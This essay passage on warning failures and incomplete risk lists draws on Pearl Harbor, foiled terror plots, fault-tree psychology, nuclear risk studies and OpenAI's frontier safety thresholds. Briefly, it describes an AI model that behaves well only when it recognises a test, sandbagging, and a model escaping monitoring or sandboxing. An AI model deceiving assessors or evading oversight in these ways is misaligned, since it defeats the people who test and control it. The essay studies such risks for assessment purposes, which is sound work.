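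In the book's foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling saw less danger in misreading signals than in a "routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely". This is very close to the complaint about mechanism-anchored assessment. But his diagnosis and Wohlstetter's imply opposite remedies. If Schelling is right that defenders expect too few dangers, a longer list should help them, but if Wohlstetter is right that they already face too much noise, every new entry gives them more false leads to follow.

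Richard Betts, a political scientist, thinks that reformers cannot escape this kind of bind. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that no reorganisation can prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous and reforms decay. He regarded many sources of error as dilemmas with no solution, and blamed the major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, since analysts had usually detected the relevant facts. The Federation of American Scientists' review of his later work (2007) gives an example. After the CIA officer Aldrich Ames was exposed as a spy for Moscow, overseers urged the agencies to restrict who could read about secret operations. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the main recommendation was to share more. Betts also observes that experts usually predict better than other people, but that a non-expert may do better in unusual situations. Nobody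 can be sure beforehand which kind of situation they are in.

Betts concludes that reformers should make small changes. That is sensible, but it doesn't tell a defender which small change to make.

### The attacks that failed

Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, tried to find out by comparing failures with successes. His book *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) pairs Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. Before both battles, American analysts obtained information, interpreted it and passed it on. The commanders in Hawaii were not receptive to warnings of a carrier attack in 1941, but Admiral Chester Nimitz was in 1942, and his forces surprised the Japanese at Midway. Dahl also compares the 11 September attacks and the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa with a 1993 plot in New York that the FBI stopped.

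The New York plotters meant to bomb the United Nations headquarters, a federal building and two road tunnels. As Dahl recounts in the Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008), the FBI had an informant among them, and agents arrested them while they were mixing fuel and fertiliser in steel drums. A few months earlier, the same agencies had failed to prevent the first bombing of the World Trade Center. Dahl thinks they stopped the later plot because that bombing had led investigators to look for similar groups and made senior officials more willing to listen to the investigators.

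Overall, Dahl concludes that attacks fail when precise, tactical warning reaches receptive decision-makers. He finds that strategic intelligence, which leaders often say they want, is usually too general to create urgency.

The larger body of evidence comes from *The Plots that Failed* (Dahl 2011), a study of 176 unsuccessful plots and attacks against Americans between 1987 and October 2010. Fifteen failed in the attempt, and the plotters called off nine. In 24 cases, the public sources were too thin or contradictory to show why the plot failed. Police, intelligence services and other outsiders stopped the remaining 128, 89 of them domestic and 39 overseas. The table shows how often each source of information contributed. Some plots appear in more than one row.

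| What helped to stop the plot | Domestic (of 89) | Overseas (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents and tips from the public | 66 | 14 |
| Intelligence or security operations abroad | 7 | 22 |
| Intercepted calls, emails and internet activity | 11 | 6 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 | 4 |
| Chance encounters with police or other officials | 8 | 1 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
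| Public threats by the plotters | 5 | 0 |

The domestic cases were often mundane. In 2006 some men took a video to an electronics shop in New Jersey and asked for a DVD copy. A shop assistant saw them on the video firing what he took to be automatic rifles, and told the police the next day. The FBI placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months. It learned that the men had chosen the Fort Dix army base as their target, where one of them had delivered pizzas, and arrested them when two tried to buy machine guns. Dahl (2021), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Department of Homeland Security*, counted 230 unsuccessful plots and attacks in the United States after 11 September, and found that traditional law enforcement had prevented the vast majority.

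This is the best historical argument for naming mechanisms. The FBI could act because it knew who the plotters were, their targets, and the weapons they were trying to buy. A bare warning that extremists might kill Americans would have given the agents in New Jersey nothing to act on. An AI developer told only that AI could cause mass deaths is in much the same position. But if tests show that a model can correct a novice's mistakes in growing a dangerous virus, the developer can block those answers, check the identity of customers who need them, or postpone the release.

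Strategic warning is still useful for slower decisions. It is too general to show where a guard should stand, but it can persuade a finance ministry to pay for more guards. Haddick wants governments to keep spare diplomatic and military resources for the surprises that will come anyway. Proctor (2024) divides warning into four functions: exploring the range of threats, monitoring specific ones, guiding action during a crisis, and delivering the message persuasively to someone with authority. Proctor thinks an intelligence service needs all four, so neither kind of warning can replace the other.

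### What the failed plots leave open

Most of the plots that Dahl describes in detail used bombs or guns, which the police knew well. In 2008 he noted that none of the recently foiled plots came from al Qaeda's "first team", and that most of the plotters were home-grown. The shop assistant in New Jersey could recognise a threat because men with rifles look threatening. A foreign student at a flight school is more ambiguous, and officials who had hardly considered suicide pilots saw little significance in Zacarias Moussaoui's arrest in 2001.

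Familiarity also misled analysts in 1962. *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) recounts that the United States stopped flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because of a political disagreement about the danger. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles there, since it had never done such a thing before.

Still, informants can reveal an unfamiliar method if someone notices the people who plan to use it. In one of Dahl's examples, the 2006 British plot that led to limits on liquids in aircraft cabins, authorities received a public tip and then placed an informant. This suggests that his finding does not directly support the practice of listing possible routes of attack. The FBI stopped the Fort Dix plotters by following particular people until it learned what they intended, not by listing ways to attack an army base. Dahl stresses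 that imaginative analysis rarely stops plots, and a list of possible routes is largely a work of imagination. In several of his cases, officials knew the means of attack because they had supplied the plotters with weapons or explosives that did not work.

The specific information also has to be right. A false lead about one route gives people a reason to relax about the others. Israeli intelligence made this mistake in 1973 when it watched Egypt's airfields, and the Army made it in Hawaii when it parked its aircraft in rows. A vague warning is less useful, but it doesn't give people a reason to relax about other routes.

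The same war also produced a specific warning that was right. *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable 10-15* (Jervis, Dahl and colleagues, 2018) reviews a book by Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott that compares failures and successes within the same war. On 12 October 1973, six days after the Egyptian attack, officials of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, bypassed normal channels to reach their chief in a meeting with the prime minister and warn him that Egypt was preparing a new offensive. The warning gave Israel time to prepare for the tank attack two days later.

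Hamas's plan was at least as specific, but Israeli officials dismissed it. Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, convincingly explains why. The officials imagined Hamas carrying out the plan against an alert Israeli army and correctly judged that Hamas would lose, but they did not ask what would happen if the army was unprepared. Wirtz connects this with an idea from Michael Handel that he calls the risk paradox. The riskier a plan is for the attacker, the less plausible it looks to the defender, who therefore doesn't prepare for it, which makes the plan less risky.

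The case is consistent with Dahl's theory, because Israel's leaders were not receptive. But receptiveness explains very little if the only sign of it is that leaders acted on the warning. Dahl makes a similar objection to Bar-Joseph and McDermott, who argue that Stalin learned from the German invasion of June 1941. Their evidence is largely that he rejected the warnings before the invasion and listened to intelligence four months later. Dahl's own account of 1993 is stronger because it names an event that made officials receptive before the second plot came to light. It also suggests that people listen best to warnings about the kind of attack they have just suffered.

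### Acting before the warning is clear

Copple once sat in on a session in which American officers tried to define "unambiguous warning" for a military plan. Each officer described what would count as an unmistakable sign of war, and all the others disagreed. After more than 90 minutes, they were further from agreement than when they started.

Copple argues that a plan should not depend on such a sign at all. Intelligence services deal in probabilities, and even a high-confidence assessment is a judgement that others can dispute. If an army will move only when it is certain, its enemy can gain time by creating some doubt. Copple therefore wants planners to rely on ambiguous warning, such as an adversary's posture and readiness for war. Even the success in Ukraine in 2022 supports her. The signs included mass troop movements and, days before the invasion, field hospitals near the border, but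 France and Germany were still caught off guard because they did not believe Vladimir Putin was serious.

This is consistent with Dahl's finding, because a defender can try hard to get precise warnings without making its basic readiness depend on them. The main objection to Copple's advice is that anyone who acts on ambiguous signs will often act for nothing, and after a while people stop responding. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, earlier signs of a Japanese attack had worked like false alarms and lowered America's guard before Pearl Harbor.

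Some of those alarms may not have been false. Handel described a second paradox, the self-negating prophecy. Suppose a general learns on Monday that the enemy will attack on Thursday, and calls up the reserves. The enemy sees this and cancels. On Friday the general has to justify an expensive mobilisation, and the situation looks the same as if the warning had been wrong. Critics will say that the general panicked, and the next warning will meet more resistance. An AI developer that adds a safeguard after a worrying test, and then sees no misuse, has the same trouble proving that the safeguard was worth adding.

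The paradox also distorts the historical record. If an attacker gives up on seeing that the defender is ready, historians may never learn that there was an attempt. Barnea (2025), in *Strategic Surprise*, discusses the Israeli scholar Azar Gat's claim that every attempt by a state to achieve strategic surprise in the twentieth century succeeded, but that count may leave out abandoned attempts. Barnea would rather improve intelligence than accept surprise as inevitable.

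### How far the evidence extends

Robert Jervis, a leading scholar of intelligence, admits in the roundtable that nearly all studies of intelligence failure, including his own, lack matching successes. Dahl acknowledges that his study of failed plots has the reverse defect. Human sources contributed to 66 of the 89 domestic plots that outsiders stopped, or about 74%. But an agency deciding whether to recruit more informants needs to know what share of plots with a human source it goes on to stop. Calculating that share requires knowing how many successful attackers also had an informant or a suspicious neighbour, and Dahl notes that the standard databases rarely record this.

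Secrecy probably biases his figures as well. Arrests lead to trials, which leave public records, but intelligence services prefer not to discuss the calls they intercept. Stronger cockpit doors may also stop plots too early for anyone to count them.

The paired cases avoid some of these problems, but there are few of them and they differ in more than the warning. Jamie Sculerati, who reviewed Dahl's book, points out that its military warnings went to commanders, who are used to acting on incomplete information, while its terrorism warnings went to investigators, who need evidence for a court. The division into successes and failures is also rough. Ikani argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warnings can succeed to varying degrees, and Ukraine seems a fair example because the American prediction was right but the invasion still went ahead. In hindsight, we can see that someone missed an opportunity,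 but not that a different decision would have prevented an attack.

These histories are also harder to apply to AI because they are about enemies who make plans. Langan Riekhof and Lin observe that surprise in war has traditionally involved someone who intended it, whereas technology can cause strategic disruption without anyone intending it or even taking part directly. The histories therefore apply best to deliberate misuse of AI. A criminal who finds one route closed will look for another, so guarding only a short list of routes may redirect the attack. An enemy can also plant false evidence. In the months before October 2023, Hamas kept its plans to couriers and secure landlines, while its members talked on lines that Israel was monitoring about a decision not to renew the fighting.

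An accident does neither of these things. Brenner points out that carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the rain, whereas governments react to one another's precautions. Engineers can also recreate a fault in a test, remove the safeguard and see whether the failure returns, which generals can't do with a cancelled invasion. But an accident has no plotters for an informant to join, which rules out the source that contributed most to the domestic successes Dahl studied. An AI system that behaved well only when it recognised a test would be harder to classify as an accident or an adversary, because it might mislead its assessors as thoroughly as Egypt misled Israel, even if nobody had meant it to.

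## How much risk a list of routes leaves out

A precise warning about one route is only useful if the danger comes by that route, so a defender who works from a list needs some idea of how much of the danger it covers. The *unlisted risk* is the probability that the outcome comes about by a route the assessment did not name. In the earlier insurer example, it was the 5% that no amount of testing could remove. Nobody can measure it directly, because anyone who knew a route well enough to measure it would have listed it. The available evidence is indirect. Psychologists have studied how well people judge what a list omits, and the nuclear industry has decades of predicted accident rates to compare with real accidents.

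### How a fault tree works

An analyst builds a fault tree by asking what could directly cause the failure at the top, then asking the same about each cause until the remaining events are simple enough for someone to estimate how often they happen. A gate connects each event to the causes below it. It is an OR gate if any one cause is enough to produce the event, and an AND gate if the event needs all of them together.

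For the insurer, the event at the top is that customers' files appear on the open internet. An OR gate connects it to three routes: an outsider breaks in through the website, an employee copies the files, or an AI agent misplaces a backup. The last route has an AND gate, because the agent has to save the files in a public folder and a nightly scan for public folders has to miss them. Suppose that the agent makes this mistake in 2% of years and the scan misses one such folder in ten. If the two failures are independent, this route has a probability of 0.2% a year. Suppose also that the break-in has a probability of 0.5% and the employee 0.3%. Small probabilities at an OR gate roughly add up, so the total is about 1.0% a year. (These figures are invented too.)

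Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, reproduce a real fault tree for radioactive waste buried in a salt deposit. Groundwater can carry the waste out after any of several events, such as accidental drilling or poor sealing of the mine shaft. A meteorite, a nuclear weapon or a volcano can release it directly. The three psychologists point out that someone has to decide by educated intuition which branches to draw and how much each one matters, even though the diagram looks objective.

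A tree can be incomplete because it lacks a branch, or because it includes every component but misses a connection between them. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the cables that controlled several safety systems ran close together, and in 1975 a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. If an analyst had given each system a 1% chance of failing and treated the failures as independent, the estimated chance of losing all five would have been one in ten billion. If the chance of a fire that disables all five is one in a thousand, that estimate is too low by a factor of ten million.

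### The car that would not start

In 1978 the same three psychologists published an experiment on whether people notice when a fault tree is missing branches. They showed college students a tree of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches with dozens of causes below them, some as specific as battery drain from packages left on the front seat of 1974 models. The students estimated how many of every 100 delays of at least a minute came from each branch. The instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover everything, and the tree included a category for "all other problems". For two of the three groups, the experimenters had removed half the branches.

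| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| What "all other problems" should have received | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

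The bottom row is based on the assumption that people would move the missing branches' whole share into the catch-all category. People who saw the full tree gave 39 percentage points to the branches missing from the first pruned tree. With those branches removed, the catch-all rose by about six points, less than a sixth of what it should have. The rest went to the battery, fuel and engine, which looked more important because the other causes weren't listed.

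Professional mechanics, with an average of about 15 years' experience, made the same kind of mistake. Those who saw the first pruned tree gave the catch-all 21.5%, but it should have received 44.1%, judging by the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 40% of the pruned branches' share to the catch-all, though this figure is rough because the two groups had only 13 and 16 people. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same bias, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still did not adjust fully.

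The 1978 experiment shows that people who read a list are poor judges of what is missing, even when they are told that something is. It doesn't show how much a typical list leaves out, because nobody counted real breakdowns. The experimenters compared the pruned groups' answers with those of people who saw the full tree, and those people may have been wrong about cars. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged a starting failure from any cause to be less likely. This result is more worrying for risk assessment, because it means a short list can make the whole danger look smaller.

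*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people underestimate the risk from causes that a fault tree omits. They may not think of the missing causes (availability). They may be unsure where a missing cause belongs and count it under a listed branch, such as an ignition fault under "battery" (ambiguity). Or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). These explanations call for different remedies. More brainstorming might help people who can't think of other causes, but it won't help readers who trust the list because experts wrote it. Readers of an AI developer's list of risks might reasonably trust it for that reason.

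### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. If $H$ is the possibility someone is judging and $A$ is the alternative, the judged probability is

$$P(H, A) = \frac{s(H)}{s(H) + s(A)},$$

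where $s$ is the support for each description, meaning roughly how strong the evidence for it seems to the person at that moment. Breaking a description into its parts usually increases its support, because the parts remind people of things they had forgotten or make them more noticeable.

Suppose a manager at the insurer considers the bare statement "our files will leak" and gives it a support of 1, against 9 for "our files will not leak". The judged probability is 10%. A consultant then replaces the first statement with "an outsider, an employee or an AI agent will leak our files". If the three parts have supports of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, their total is 2, against the same 9, and the judged probability rises to 2/11, or about 18%, even though the company's security hasn't changed. The theory describes how people judge probability and doesn't establish whether 10% or 18% is closer to the truth.

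Doctors behave as the theory predicts. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half the doctors divided 100% probability among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others also had three more diagnoses to choose from, including appendicitis. The short list's "none of the above" included the same possibilities as the long list's three extra diagnoses and its own "none of the above" combined. Doctors gave it 50% on average, but gave those four items a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis got 31% from the doctors with the short list and 16% from those with the long one.

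The wording also affected decisions about care. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether they would order a head scan for a woman with lupus, fever and a headache. Both versions of the case said that many diagnoses were possible. When sinusitis was the only example, 20% wanted the scan, compared with 32% when the examples also included more serious conditions such as bleeding around the brain.

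### When a longer list makes things worse

A longer list does not always make an estimate more accurate, because the same theory predicts that detail can push the estimate too high. In another of the medical experiments, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack, and each judged the probability of one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer than that. Exactly one of these had to happen, so the averages should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. When medical students judged the probabilities of only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the averages added up to 99%. The physicians' error therefore seems to come from weighing one detailed possibility against a vague collection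 of others.

AI risk assessors could easily make the same error. Suppose a developer asks four specialists each to estimate the chance of mass deaths by a different route, then adds up their answers. Each specialist would be in the same position as the Tel Aviv physicians, so the sum could be well above the real risk even if the list of routes was incomplete.

Vivid dangers also distort people's estimates of risk. Slovic and colleagues report that people thought homicide killed nearly four times as many Americans as diabetes, when diabetes killed about twice as many as homicide. The errors closely matched the amount of newspaper coverage, though coverage may follow public opinion as well as shape it. They also describe how leading recombinant DNA researchers came to regret publicising remote risks of contamination, as the discussion moved to ever more frightening scenarios. Talking about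 an unlikely danger can make it easier to imagine, and so make it seem more probable.

Adding untypical examples to a description can lower its judged probability. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, told students about Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some judged how likely it was that Sarah hated some types of pets, others that she hated "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and others "horses or some other types of pets". Across all the stories, the average judgment was 56% without an example, 57% with a typical example such as tarantulas, and 45% with an untypical one such as horses. Logically, mentioning horses can't make the statement less likely. The experiment used only a handful of stories and the effect varied between them, so its size is uncertain. But the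 drop contradicts support theory, which says that spelling out a possibility should never reduce its judged probability. A list that includes some far-fetched routes to a catastrophe may therefore make readers take the catastrophe less seriously.

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. An assessor who spells out the ways the insurer's files could leak should be equally specific about the ways each attempt could fail. It would also help to estimate the total risk from a source outside the list, such as how often similar companies lose their customers' data.

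### What an incomplete list does to a safeguard

The insurer's tree gave a total of 1.0% a year. Suppose that the routes on it make up 70% of the true risk, a figure that is also invented. The true total is then 1.0% divided by 0.7, or about 1.43%, of which 0.43 percentage points come from unlisted routes. The insurer then pays for safeguards that halve the listed risk. The true total falls from 1.43% to 0.93%, a cut of 35%, but a manager who looks only at the tree will report a cut of 50%.

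Some of the risk may also move. A thief who can't get in through the website may try the printing firm that mails the insurer's letters. If half of the risk that the safeguards removed goes to unlisted routes in this way, the total is 1.18% and the cut is only 17.5%. In general, let $c$ be the share of the true risk that the list covers, $r$ the fraction of the listed risk that the safeguards remove, and $d$ the fraction of the removed risk that moves to unlisted routes. Then

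$$\text{cut in total risk} = c \times r \times (1 - d).$$

The table shows the result of halving a listed risk of 1.0% a year for different values of $c$.

| Share of true risk on the list | True total before | Cut if nothing moves | Cut if half moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.11% | 45% | 22.5% |
| 70% | 1.43% | 35% | 17.5% |
| 50% | 2.00% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 3.33% | 15% | 7.5% |

Because of displacement, an insurer whose list covers 90% of the risk but whose attackers adapt gets less from its safeguards than one whose list covers only half the risk but whose attackers don't adapt. So it's useful to estimate $d$ separately for attackers and accidents. An accident such as the misplaced backup doesn't adapt, so $d$ should be close to zero. For an attacker, $d$ depends on how much harder the next route is. If the printing firm is just as easy to rob, closing the website achieves almost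 nothing. But the thief probably chose the website because it was easiest, and some thieves will give up when they find it closed. Some safeguards, such as encryption, also reduce the unlisted risk, so the total reduction is larger than the table suggests.

Displaced risk can even outweigh a safeguard's benefit. Slovic and colleagues cite research on dams and levees, which prevent many floods but encourage people to build on the flood plain. Floods become rarer, but each one does so much more damage that the average yearly loss rises. The added loss comes from people taking more risk in response to a safeguard, not from an attacker. A company might do the same if a reassuring safety test led it to give an AI agent access to more of its files.

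### Fifty years of nuclear lists

Nuclear engineers have made the longest sustained attempt to list the routes to a rare disaster. Their method, *probabilistic risk assessment*, combines fault trees and similar diagrams with estimated failure rates to calculate the probability of an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pioneered this approach in its 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, often called by its report number, WASH-1400. Researchers have since adapted the method to AI.

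In a short article, *The Reactor Safety Study*, NRC historian Thomas Wellock describes the three-year, $3 million project. Officials at the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power, wanted to convince the public that serious accidents were very unlikely. Fault trees were good at finding hidden weaknesses in a reactor, but the calculated odds of a meltdown could be realistic only if the engineers had enough data and were imaginative enough to identify the important accident sequences. The study estimated the chance of a complete core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia.

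Critics attacked the number and, even more, the confidence behind it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the government's use of the study as proof that reactors were safe. The commission then appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which praised the method but was certain the study had understated its uncertainty, though it couldn't say by how much. Its reasons included too little data and poor statistics. These faults affect the numbers assigned to the branches, so they would remain even if no branch were missing.

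The complaint about uncertainty agrees with laboratory findings. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains some quantity, the true value should fall outside it 2% of the time, but Slovic and colleagues report that it falls outside 20% to 50% of the time. The Reactor Safety Study used the same procedure to set its ranges. An overconfident assessment can still overstate the risk, however. A reply to the Lewis review, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, concluded that the study's ranges were probably too narrow by a factor of 13, but also that its average risk was too high by a factor of 12.

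The commission disowned the study's executive summary early in 1979. About two months later, on 28 March, an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania destroyed a reactor. John Kemeny, who led the presidential inquiry, described the first fault as "extremely small and unimportant" (Kemeny (1979), in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*). A relief valve then stuck open, and cooling water kept escaping (EPRI Journal, 1980). The operators, who had poor training and a badly designed control room, repeatedly misdiagnosed the problem.

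The Three Mile Island accident also rescued the study's reputation. Wellock points out that the study had already identified small losses of coolant and operator error as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown. Three Mile Island is therefore poor evidence that lists miss the routes that matter. It is more like the air raid on Pearl Harbor, which was also on an official list, though the listing didn't change what people did on the day. But "a small leak and a human mistake" would fit many different accidents, so whether the study predicted this one depends on how much detail a prediction needs.

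#### Predicted and observed accidents

The argument revived after three reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Critics complained that serious accidents had been more frequent than the models implied, and that the models had not predicted what happened at Fukushima. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, replied for the NRC. Their figures concern *core damage*, a less severe state than a complete meltdown, and the table gives them as accidents per 100,000 reactor-years. (One reactor running for a year is one reactor-year.)

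| Source of the estimate | Core-damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| World record: six accidents in 15,400 reactor-years | About 40 (plausible range 20 to 70) |
| American record: one accident in about 3,840 reactor-years | About 30 (plausible range 1 to 80) |
| Recent risk models of 61 American reactors | About 5 on average (from 0.4 to 10) |

The worldwide record of reactor accidents looks about eight times worse than the American models predict. Siu and colleagues object that this comparison treats all reactors as the same, although their designs, sites and regulations differ greatly. It also ignores the improvements made after earlier accidents, including Three Mile Island. Counting Fukushima as three independent accidents is also doubtful, since the same tsunami struck all three reactors.

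These are good objections, but the last one doesn't explain the gap by itself. Even if Fukushima counts once, four accidents remain. At the modelled rate of 5 per 100,000 reactor-years, we would expect 0.77 accidents worldwide, and the chance of four or more is below 1%. Either reactors elsewhere and in the past were much more dangerous than American reactors are now, which is quite plausible, or the models are too optimistic. The American record can't settle which, because even at the modelled rate there was a 17% chance of at least one accident in 3,840 reactor-years.

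Even a reliable gap between predicted and observed accidents wouldn't measure the unlisted risk, because the models might include every important sequence but give some of them rates that are too low. The complaint about Fukushima's scenario is more relevant to unlisted risk, but George Apostolakis, the commissioner who started the NRC's project, thought it reflected a misunderstanding of what the models are. Siu and colleagues do accept that a large gap should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues are more critical in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (2018). They consider the models weak at estimating the overall level of risk and would supplement them with statistics on *precursors*, events that might have led to core damage but didn't.

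### How often the next incident is a new type

Records of smaller incidents can also show how quickly new kinds of incident are appearing. The standard tool is the *Good–Turing estimate*. Suppose an archive holds 200 AI incidents, sorted by type, and 30 of them are each the only one of their type. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type is 30/200, or 15%.

If an assessor removes one of the 200 incidents from the archive at random and treats it as if it hasn't happened yet, it will look new only if no other incident shares its type, which is true of 30 of them. The next real incident should be in a similar position, so the chance that it is of a new type should be about 30 in 200. Types that have appeared only once therefore give information about types that have never appeared. If nearly every incident repeated an earlier one, the assessor could be fairly confident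 that few types were missing.

The 15% is a share of incidents and doesn't measure how severe they are. An assessor can't tell from a hundred small leaks whether the one disaster that matters will come by a familiar route, so the insurer can't use this figure in place of the 30% of risk that was missing from its list. The figure also depends on how finely someone sorts the archive. The clerk's script repeats many earlier cases if the type is "an employee leaks files", but it may be the only case if the type is "an employee leaks files with a script written by an AI model". An assessor should fix the categories before counting, and make them narrow enough that incidents of the same type would call for the same safeguard.

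A more serious difficulty is that the method assumes each incident is an independent draw from the same mixture of types. With AI, the mixture changes as developers release new models, companies give them new jobs, and attackers change their methods when a safeguard blocks the old ones. If most of the 200 incidents came from chatbots that only answered questions, they are a poor guide to agents that can move a company's files. The NRC's objection to worldwide accident statistics was similar. The nuclear industry's changes mostly made reactors safer, so old accidents may overstate the present danger, whereas new abilities and uses of AI probably create new types of incident faster than the archive suggests. An assessor can test this by going through the archive in date order and recalculating the estimate before each incident. If new types have turned up more often than estimated, 15% is probably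 too low for the next incident.

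## How AI developers and laws choose the routes they assess

How much of a danger a list covers depends on the rules for adding harms to it. AI developers publish their rules in *frontier safety frameworks*, which are policies for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from their most capable models. A harm must pass several rounds of selection before anyone tests a model for it. It can be excluded because it is unlikely, but also because nobody knows how to test for it, because it seems to belong under another policy, or because defending against it would cost too much.

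### From a conceivable harm to a test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusually explicit about which risks qualify. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The insurer's leak would be too small to qualify, which seems reasonable, since OpenAI has other safeguards for smaller harms.

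OpenAI applies five criteria above that level. A hypothetical accident can illustrate how they work. A hospital software company uses an AI model to maintain its program for calculating drug doses. The model confuses two units in an update that goes out to thousands of hospitals, and thousands of patients die before anyone traces the cause.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How the dosing error fares |
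|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal pathway from frontier AI to the severe harm | Passes: the steps are easy to describe |
| Measurable | Tests of capability can closely track the potential for harm | Fails: the harm comes from a mistake, so a high score doesn't signal danger |
| Severe | A plausible threat model leads to severe harm | Passes, if thousands die |
| Net new | With the tools of about 2021, the same actor could not have caused the harm at that scale or cost | Probably fails: human programmers can make the same error |
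| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nothing can put it right | Passes: nobody can reverse the deaths |

Neither failure depends on how likely the accident is. The first criterion would also exclude harms that many people fear but nobody can explain, because OpenAI can't track a risk until someone has described a route to it.

A risk that meets all five criteria becomes a *Tracked Category*, with its own threat model, tests and capability thresholds (levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards). In 2025 OpenAI had three: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It also had five *Research Categories*, which it studied without setting thresholds. These included *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test), the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and nuclear and radiological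 weapons.

OpenAI previously tracked nuclear weapons. One reason it stopped is that fissile material is hard to get, which makes the harm harder to cause. Another is that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting. That limits OpenAI's assessment but does not reduce the danger.

OpenAI leaves out more routes when it turns a category into a threshold, and the threshold into a test. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it meaningfully helps a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human intervention. Neither threshold clearly covers an expert who uses the model to speed up production of a known agent.

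OpenAI's tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release. OpenAI also uses the results to assess chemical weapons risk, because it considers biological attacks potentially worse. A model that is unusually capable in chemistry could therefore stay below the threshold.

OpenAI runs automated tests first. If a model scores below a level fixed in advance, the company's Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further work. The testers try to bring out as much ability as the attacker in the threat model could, so how hard they try also depends on which attacker they imagined. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do, which allows for misjudging the model's ability on a listed route but not for leaving a route off the list.

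The cybersecurity thresholds also concern skill. A model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit useful flaws. It is Critical if it can do this against many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI also warns that a model with these skills that could act alone for long periods might get past monitoring or *sandboxing* (isolation from outside systems) in OpenAI's own laboratory. OpenAI had thought of this route in 2025, but long-range autonomy, one of the two abilities involved, was a Research Category without a threshold.

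Finally, OpenAI lists the plausible ways a severe harm could happen after it releases the model, and matches safeguards to each. It plans separately for malicious users and for misaligned models, which cause harm by themselves. The dosing error involves neither, because the hospital programmers mean well and a model that confuses two units may be trying to do exactly what they asked. OpenAI describes malicious users and misaligned models as two of the main ways that harm could occur, so it does not claim to have covered everything.

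### OpenAI's list since 2025

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk, but the 2025 version removed it. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would address them through a ban on using its products for political campaigning and through investigations of influence operations.

OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, make the same criticism of OpenAI's exclusions in general. Persuasion may have failed the requirement of instant or irreversible harm, since a campaign to mislead voters works slowly and people can argue for years about whether it worked.

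In May 2026 persuasion returned under another name. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European law, has four risk categories:

- *Cyber offence*: large and sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical systems.
- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm*, from attacks or accidents.
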